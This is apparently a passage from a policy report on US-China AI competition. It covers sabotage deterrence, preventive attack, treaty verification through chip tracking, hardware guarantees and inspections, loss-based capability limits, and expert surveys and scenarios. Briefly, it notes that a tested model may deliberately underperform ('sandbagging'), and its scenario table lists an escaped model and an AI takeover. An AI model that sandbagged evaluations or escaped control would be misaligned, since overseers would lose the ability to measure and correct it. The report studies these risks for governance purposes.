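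However, a delay might be enough. If the leader is eight months ahead, sabotage that sets it back eight months brings the two sides level, provided the rival keeps working. The leader would have a strong reason to retaliate against the rival's data centres. In role-playing exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and AI development continued on both sides at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development.

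Role-playing games are weak evidence, as Abecassis accepts, but the pattern is plausible. It would be a kind of balance, with both sides slowed and neither able to pull far ahead. Abecassis argues, however, that delay alone is too weak a threat against a state that hopes for world dominance or fears subjugation. The threat would then have to include targets outside AI, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

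### Would anyone believe the threat?

A laggard that attacked the leader's data centres would risk severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear war, so American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff. Bombing a data centre to stop AI training would also mean attacking what is now a normal commercial activity.

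Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They add that most people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. That is fair, but governments learned how nuclear deterrence worked only after the destruction of two cities and years of crises, and they may have to learn about AI much faster.

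Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a state halts its project because of a threat, it loses the project, just as it would if its rival carried out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope the attack never comes. But the two losses are not equal, because a state that stops short of superintelligence keeps its chips, data centres and ordinary AI business, and it could lose all three in an attack. The objection is stronger when the threat is covert interference that would ruin one training run and leave the hardware intact.

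### Retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney worry that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because a state acts before the danger arrives instead of punishing an attack afterwards. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to be cautious even without knowing who would carry it out.

This answers the worry about deterring the project, but not the worry about what happens after the sabotage. The victim will suspect someone and may retaliate against the wrong country. It may also mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one, especially if the same electricity grid supplies its data centres and its military bases. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help, though a government that had just carried out covert sabotage would be unlikely to use it to admit responsibility.

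Mazarr makes a more basic criticism. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still strike back. MAIM, by contrast, requires states to keep the ability to strike first and be ready to use it. Because so much would depend on uncertain intelligence, he and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state might also rush to build superintelligence, hoping it would provide protection before a rival could act.

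Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments don't need a theory to consider sabotage. But a theory can make sabotage seem respectable, and officials who plan openly for attacks on data centres will find them easier to order.

### How likely is it to slow AI?

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney tried to estimate how likely the argument is to hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

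Delaney describes that 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions that chance should be higher, because the first two steps already include a six-month delay and together have a 42% chance. The 25% is the chance that the attacks cause a delay and the United States then gives way. The remaining 17 percentage points cover the worrying cases, in which China has attacked and the United States has not backed down.

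His numbers are personal guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points cuts the result from 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. They are still useful because they show that three things must all happen: Chinese leaders must fear superintelligence, act on that fear effectively and persuade Washington to stop.

### Protecting data centres instead

By September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja were presenting MAIM as temporary. It would have to prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. That aim is more modest and easier to defend than a permanent balance of threats.

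In 2026 critics offered two alternatives that depend on resilience. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres by hardening, hiding and dispersing them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring attacks by making AI development hard to disrupt. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their weapons well enough to survive a first strike.

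These plans give the opposite advice from MAIM on whether to protect data centres, and the disagreement is about how fast superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. No single moment would then justify an attack, and leaving data centres exposed would only tempt rivals to strike. But if a fleet of AI researchers could produce a sudden leap, well-protected data centres would let the leader complete it without interference.

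Mazarr's plan combines heavy investment with hidden data centres, which Beijing could see as preparation for a breakout, another case of the security dilemma. Hiding and dispersing chips would also make any later agreement harder to verify. Protecting models against cyberattacks and theft is easier to justify, because it keeps them away from criminals and terrorists as well as rival states.

### When would a state attack first?

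MAIM is a form of preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that create pressure for such attacks and apply them to AI. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 430* (2025), they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He thinks people who advise governments may therefore increase the danger by explaining how powerful AI could become.

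Leaders' beliefs about the chance that a rival will come to dominate their state can determine whether an attack seems worthwhile, even if the facts about the technology are the same. Suppose an attack would halve that chance but carry a 15% risk of nuclear war, which the leaders consider as bad as domination. If they put the chance of domination at 20%, attacking would raise the total risk of either outcome to about 24%, but if they put it at 60%, attacking would lower the total to about 40%.

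History suggests that a country's nuclear weapons make other states very reluctant to attack it. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the possibility of a similar strike in 1969, after China had the bomb. Neither country attacked. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those three countries had nuclear weapons. An attack can also backfire, as when Iraq responded to the 1981 strike with a larger secret programme.

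Mueller gives further reasons for doubt in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, steal or copy what it could, and then put the technology to better use. Its leaders might doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private laboratory. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. He therefore thinks a losing state would have time to try something other than war.

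Russia may be a greater danger than China in this respect. It has a large nuclear arsenal, but its AI industry is too weak to catch up on its own. A balance between the United States and China would do little to reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

### Taiwan's chip factories

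Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a state could damage a rival's AI industry without attacking the rival's territory. A Chinese blockade or invasion of the island would cut American companies off from their main supplier. China would lose access too, but US export controls have already reduced what it can buy, and each new restriction further reduces what it would lose.

Taiwan's chip factories are still a poor reason for China to start a war. The United States would keep the chips it already had, so an AI project close to completion could continue. An invasion might also destroy the factories or cut them off from the foreign tools and materials they need. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI rivalry, and its leaders are more likely to fight over the island itself.

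The greater risk is that a war over Taiwan would spread to AI. Mueller notes that either power might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney agrees that further attacks would seem less outrageous once fighting had begun. The taboo against striking data centres would then disappear for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the danger by giving both sides less to gain or lose there. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more advanced chips at home.

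### Do arms races lead to war?

An AI race could also cause a war that neither side planned. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers since 1816. War followed 23 of the 28 that took place during an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each world war many times, once for each pair of enemies. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different methods. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that about three quarters of the wars did not follow one.

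Later research supports the narrower finding that arms races between existing rivals are associated with a higher chance of war. The United States and China are already rivals, so the finding applies to them. But it is a correlation among a small number of cases, most of them from before the nuclear age, and it may partly reflect states arming because they already expect war. It is reasonable to treat an AI race as a warning sign that adds somewhat to the danger, though nobody knows how much.

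The Cold War arms race, the largest in history, ended without a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn against taking much comfort from that. They attribute the outcome to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded, and that relied on direct communication and on leaders having hours to decide. AI could take away some of that time. Smaller wars also give the great powers places to test AI weapons and see what their rivals have, which can speed up a race.

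Rendall and colleagues add that AI could make the balance of power harder to judge. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military computers. Both sides could then believe they were likely to win.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive superintelligence?

The case for sabotage is strongest if superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that it would. He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it. By the same logic, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

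A disarming first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If it depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. Backups could improve the odds, but the attacker could not be confident in any estimate of them because it could never rehearse the operation against the real enemy.

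The defender would also respond, for example by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal. Better missile defences would encourage states to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans, is partly a response to American missile defence. In an extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory.

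Hendrycks and Khoja take the opposite view. They argue that the main danger is how fast superintelligence could develop and field one new weapon after another, more than any particular weapon. A rival might counter the first and still be defenceless against the third. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat the question as open, but say that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, a state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and coerce others.

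Fearon's argument is more convincing for the 2030s, because new weapons need factories, tests and trained crews, while many of the countermeasures use technology that already exists. His case is weaker for countries with small arsenals, which have fewer weapons to hide, and for a future in which AI-run factories can produce new weapons in weeks. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could manipulate the leaders who give the orders, because he sees no obvious defence against it.

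If governments accepted Fearon's argument, they would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to sabotage the leader, but they may not accept it in time. Fearon himself sees some risk in a crisis, when each side might worry that the other was about to strike first. The countermeasures could add to that risk. A missile that needs no instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but its owner could not call it back if the warning of an attack turned out to be false.

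## Could verified limits keep rivals in balance?

Verified limits on AI training could keep the United States and China in balance if each side could catch the other cheating before it gained a useful lead. Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres almost at once, but most tools for checking what those chips are doing still need years of work. Better training methods would also weaken any limit on compute, so both governments would have to keep revising it.

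### Why arms control is rare

Rivals that arm against each other often end up much poorer and no safer. In principle, they could agree to maintain the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they hardly ever do. The usual answer, that each side fears secret cheating, doesn't explain why states refuse inspections that could prove their honesty.

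Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to attack the place they are inspecting. Inspections under an agreement must therefore be open enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

In their model, leaving out the small discount on future payoffs, inspections deter cheating if

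[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given year, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheating state gains from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is what it loses if the agreement ends.

Suppose λ is 5%, *S* is 4, *k* is 0.2 and *G* is 40. The chance of detection must then be at least 42% a year, or at least 68% if *G* is 60. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. An agreement is then possible if *G* is 40 but not if it is 60. A large winner's advantage in AI would raise *G*, making an agreement both more tempting to break and harder to verify.

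Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

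This obstacle can sometimes be overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, once the risk to their other secrets looked small enough. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, concludes from a range of cases that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

Frontier AI data centres are few and large, which makes them easier to inspect, but inspections could expose secrets. The same chips may serve armies and spy agencies, and a thief could carry away a model's weights on a few storage drives. The United States and China would also face different risks. Private companies own most American data centres and journalists often write about them, so inspectors would learn less new information there than in China, where the state keeps more secret. But the United States has more advanced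 models, so it has more to lose from theft.

Even friendly inspections can involve evidence too sensitive to publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An AI treaty could work similarly, with inspectors who see a great deal but report only whether a state is complying. But neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept such a report from an organisation based in the other country.

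### What inspectors could check

Two technical reports cover most of the options: Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and spying** | Large data centres and their power supplies | Small sites, and most of what the chips are doing | In use now |
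| **Counting chips on site, with cameras** | Chips that leave or join a declared data centre | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing | Could start at once if governments let inspectors in |
| **Tracking chips from the factory** | Smuggling and secret stockpiles | Chips sold before tracking began | Needs chipmakers and their governments to cooperate |
| **Chips that report their own location** | Chips that someone has moved | Chips whose secret key someone has extracted, so that they report a false location | Needs more secure chips |
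| **Re-running a sample of declared work** | False records of what the chips did | Work on chips that nobody declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| **Slow connections between groups of chips** | Prevents large training runs, and inspectors can see faster connections | Training small enough for one group | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| **Tests in a sealed computing environment** | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Abilities that the tests do not reveal | Simple versions are close, but state hackers might defeat them |
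| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Hidden projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Could start at once |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. Few companies can make the best chips, and developers are learning to train one model across many distant sites. Under the hypothetical treaty of 2030, a country need not declare a data centre with fewer than 20,000 chips. If an AI chip in 2030 performs 4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly ten times as many as Nvidia's H100, a single site just below that threshold would need 40 years for a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁹ FLOP. Fifty such sites, linked without any loss of efficiency, would need less than ten months.

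Inspectors must also know what declared chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and a verifier could repeat a sample of them to see whether the results match. If the register accounts for nearly every hour of work, too few hours remain for a forbidden run. If inspectors could account for 98% of the work of a million chips over a year, the other 2% would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fortieth of the treaty's limit.

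Limiting the speed of connections between chips would reveal less about the work they do. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the code. At the speed assumed above, one group would need about 6,000 years to reach 10²⁹ FLOP.

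Harack and colleagues address the secrecy problem more directly. In their proposal, each computation would produce a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but can later be used to prove that nobody has changed them. The inspected country would then send the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Programs there would check the data against the treaty's rules and give the inspectors only the result. This could provide transparency with little loss of security, but the neutral site would be one of the most attractive targets for spies.

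The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices in the network equipment. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. They expect that a few years of serious work would let states verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, even if training could be scattered over many sites and algorithms improved quickly. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

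Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think the vast majority of the methods they describe would need years of research before they could be used, although physical access can often replace missing technology. In either case, the years count from when governments begin serious work, which Washington and Beijing have not agreed to do. The work would have to start very soon for these tools to be ready for a treaty in 2030.

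Testing models before release is a weaker basis for a treaty than counting chips. A sealed environment might prove that the inspectors had the right model, but testing methods are still immature, and a model may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". Test results also provide no evidence about models that the developer never submitted.

### A very low limit

The most restrictive detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, partly to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

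The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold that several governments use to identify the most powerful models. It would have ruled out the training run behind DeepSeek's breakthrough, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban this strict slows breakout because a state that broke it would start far from superintelligence, which would give its rivals more time to respond.

The low limit also makes small violations easier. About 1,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so inspectors would have to keep track of very small groups of chips. Violating the invented treaty would take roughly a million much faster chips, which are far harder to hide. MIRI's draft therefore allows more time after a violation but requires much closer inspection before it, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be severe.

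The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, and into anything else that would undermine the limits, because a discovery could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce these restrictions. The restrictions are probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, since two researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. To be sure nobody was doing this, inspectors would have to question scientists in companies, universities and defence laboratories.

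### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose hardware that would do part of an inspector's job. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. Depending on the agreement, it would either only prove what the chip had done or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules, such as a limit on training. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

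Neither power would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. Or each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each would want its enclosures to be impossible for the other to open. They think it could be tolerable for the added cost to rise from, say, 5% of a chip's price to 10%.

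Inspectors would also examine finished devices at random. If they thoroughly tested one in every 1,000, their chance of finding at least one doctored device would be 63% if there were 1,000 of them, 99% if there were 5,000, and only 0.1% if there were one. Random checks would therefore work well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft, because one doctored device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

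The system would also have to deal with the millions of AI chips that have no guarantee processor, and there will be more of them the longer governments wait. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry for these chips.

### What would the first defector gain?

Aarne and Petrie's analysis suggests that a comprehensive agreement of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions, although the analysis allows each state only two choices. Stability depends on how much a state raises its chance of winning by defecting first, so the most stable agreement is the one that minimizes this gain.

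The four-worlds model can put rough numbers on the test. Suppose two level rivals both hold back, with *W* = 1, so that each expects a payoff of 0.5. One defects in secret. When the other finds out it races too, and the defector keeps whatever head start it has gained. If *p* is the defector's new chance of winning, its payoff is 0.85*p* − 0.15*C*, because the race carries a 15% risk of losing control whoever wins. Defection pays only if this exceeds 0.5. With σ = 0.1, and a month of progress worth 0.025 as before, the results are:

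| Cost of lost control | Chance of winning above which defection pays | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| ***C* = 0.5** | 68% | 2.9 months |
| ***C* = 1** | 76% | 4.7 months |
| ***C* = 2** | 94% | 11.1 months |

Without an agreement, evenly matched rivals with *C* = 1 would both race. Both would do better to hold back if inspectors could expose cheating before it gained 4.7 months of progress. For a rival eight months behind, the threshold is similar, at about 4.9 months. So inspections need not be perfect or immediate, which agrees with Coe and Vaynman's result, but they must expose cheating before it gains that much progress.

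The head start is measured in months of progress at the normal pace, so spare chips shorten the time available. A defector whose stockpile doubled that pace could gain 4.7 months of progress in about ten weeks.

Rules built into the chips could lengthen that time again. A state that decided to break an agreement would first have to defeat thousands of enclosures or build new chips, and its rival might notice. But the rival's chips would have the same rules built in, and these could block its response unless the agreement released both sides at once after a proven violation.

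### What might have saved the invented treaty

The 2030 treaty would have gained most from a right to inspect any suspected site within, say, 14 days. Beijing could not then have kept inspectors out of its western data centre until Washington gave an explanation. If inspectors had found nothing, the United States would have lost its main reason to leave.

The treaty also lacked a way to settle the factual dispute. If the parties had required slow connections between groups of chips in data centres that only ran finished systems, inspectors could have tested China's claim about the site by looking at the cables. If each country had also declared the chips that its companies used abroad, China would have had some way to check whether an American company had split a training run between two allied countries.

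The parties could have slowed any sprint by capping the number of chips or keeping the surplus under joint guard. A year's notice instead of 90 days would also have given the other side more time to prepare, if inspections continued until the last day.

These changes would help most if the rivals wanted the treaty to last and feared being cheated. If leaders thought losing control would do little harm (*C* = 0.5), a three-month head start would be enough to tempt them to cheat, and inspectors might not work that fast. In that case, only a smaller prize for winning would make the treaty safe.

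### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Better training methods could quickly erode the treaty's cap. If they became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2035 would produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2030.

An international agency could lower the limit to make up for this, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes. To hold capability constant, the agency would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2035. An undeclared site with just under 20,000 chips, which would have needed 40 years to exceed the original limit, could exceed the new one in two months. The parties would therefore have to declare and inspect smaller and smaller sites, and inspections would become more intrusive with each cut to the limit.

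Each cut would also need agreement from governments whose companies had just made the discoveries that prompted it. A fixed schedule of automatic cuts could avoid an annual quarrel, but it would soon be too strict or too loose, because nobody can forecast the pace of discovery years ahead, especially if AI does much of the research.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

Some AI companies would prefer to limit what models can do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence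 than give up human control.

Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's general intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for OpenAI's models when they began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely fragments, respectively.

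Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes a first common limit that developers would not pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. There may be little time to agree on one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysts Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one.

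A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model on the same chips, the loss falls and the limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who makes this point and notes that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers measure loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model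 for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

This last objection is the most serious for a treaty, because it describes the mistake the naval powers made when they limited battleships and then competed in cruisers. A limit on loss could still help, but a treaty would need a second limit on reinforcement learning or on the finished model's abilities.

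Different companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per fragment. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts no better than the first. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would correct this, but the text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

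Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, as The Rupture Brief points out. Downes (2026), commenting on the OpenAI proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal that includes a measurable quantity. But a limit that each company sets, measures and enforces itself would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival state.

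Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists other measures the company wants to publish: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company. The first measure is close to what worries supporters of sabotage, who would draw the line where AI takes over AI research. It is also easy to dispute, because honest observers could disagree about how much AI contributed to a discovery.

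A US-China agreement would probably work best if it combined the two kinds of limit. Inspectors can count chips without a developer's help, but they can measure a model's loss only after the developer has trained it and handed it over. Compute could therefore remain the legal limit, and capability scores could show when to lower it. Each year both countries could submit the best models they had trained under the cap to the neutral data centre, which would test them on the same secret text and on a range of practical tasks. Either country might submit a weaker model to avoid a lower cap, so the agreement would also need penalties for hiding the best one.

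## What do expert surveys and scenarios expect of the 2030s?

Foreign-policy experts mostly expect the major powers to have separate AI rules in 2035, but they are almost evenly divided on how many countries and companies will be able to build frontier AI. In the best-known scenarios, the United States and China accept binding limits on AI only after a serious scare, if at all.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

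Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 362 people about AI in 2035. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be, on a scale from a separate framework for each major country to common, enforced rules that all of them follow. Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of respondents scored coherence below 50 out of 100, and 52% scored it below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29. These scores are a forecast of fragmented governance but not necessarily of a race, because the scale does not measure how fast anyone develops AI.

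Another question was how many actors would be able to build frontier AI. Of the respondents, 46% expected it to stay with two or three, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10% chose a score near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, or only about what counts as spreading. If the 54% are right, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the developers it needed to restrain.

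Together, the two results show that most people on each side of the split expected weak governance, because those who expected strong governance were too few to form a majority of either side, even if they had all been on the same one.

Respondents also judged how particular events would change their forecasts:

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious AI accident** | More than 60% expect fewer actors | More than 70% expect more coherence, 9% little effect |
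| **Binding international treaty** | 43% expect fewer actors | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| **US-China conflict** | 53% expect fewer actors | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| **Large protests against AI** | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

The answer about a treaty is nearly true by definition, since a binding treaty is a set of common rules. The answers about an accident and about conflict are more informative. Respondents thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely starting point for a wider binding agreement, so a conflict would block that route.

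Respondents also thought military AI made war between great powers more likely, and only 5% believed that governments were keeping pace with the technology domestically. Nearly 70% expected frontier AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of non-state actor.

### Who answered

The Council invited its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes in other countries. Of those who responded, 237 completed every section and another 119 answered only the first two. Of the roughly 230 who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 68% were men. Some 73% rated themselves as familiar with international relations, but only 39% with AI technology.

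Only about seven respondents came from East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides almost no evidence of what experts in China expect. Answers also differed by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those 65 or older. About 57% of respondents under 65 expected concentration, so excluding the oldest group would reverse the headline result.

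The survey closed before the Washington summit of September 2026. The new dialogue and incident channel might have raised the coherence score a little.

### Where coordination fails in the scenarios

A scenario is a story about how events could unfold, and its author does not have to think it is likely. Scenarios are mainly useful for showing which assumption changes the outcome.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five futures in July 2025, each with two endings. The centre's *The future of AI* sorts them by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the full stories. *AI 2027*, which a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, also has two endings. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later added a variant, *What Happens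 When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026). African Futures and Innovation has four scenarios that run to 2050: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and the worst case, World@War.

| Scenario | Where coordination fails | What follows | Assumption that decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | Governments ignore the risks of open models until hackers exploit them | Cheap, useful AI, or a wave of cyberattacks | Whether one last giant training run succeeds |
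| **Big AI** | Governments cannot stand up to three American companies | Fast growth with unemployment, or companies that dictate laws | American control of the best chips |
| **Diplomacy** | In 2029 the two powers limit the release of models but not their development | A licensing treaty, or a pause that starts to unravel | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI |
| **Arms Race** | In 2028 Washington refuses a pause it cannot verify | War, or a truce among three blocs | The lack of reliable verification |
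| **Take-off** | Governments back their own companies and never seriously try | Abundance under machine management, or an AI takeover | Whether AI systems truly share human aims |
| ***AI 2027*** | In 2027 an American committee must decide whether to slow down, with China close behind | Human extinction, or superintelligence under the control of a few Americans | Whether the committee slows down and can shut off a dangerous model |
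| **Competing AIs** | In 2027 more than a dozen countries adopt an escaped model | Near-war, then a treaty | Whether at least one leading AI is trustworthy |
| **World@War** | Wars spread from the Middle East or elsewhere | A world order centred on China | The collapse of Western alliances |

### Scenarios that depend on verification

In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments set up secret AI projects, and Chinese spies steal American models. In July 2028, with China falling behind, its president proposes a pause in military AI and links it to Chinese action against Taiwan. The United States replies that a pause would be meaningless without a way to verify it. In one ending, China invades Taiwan, and each side attacks the other's data centres. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the United States agrees to a partial pause.

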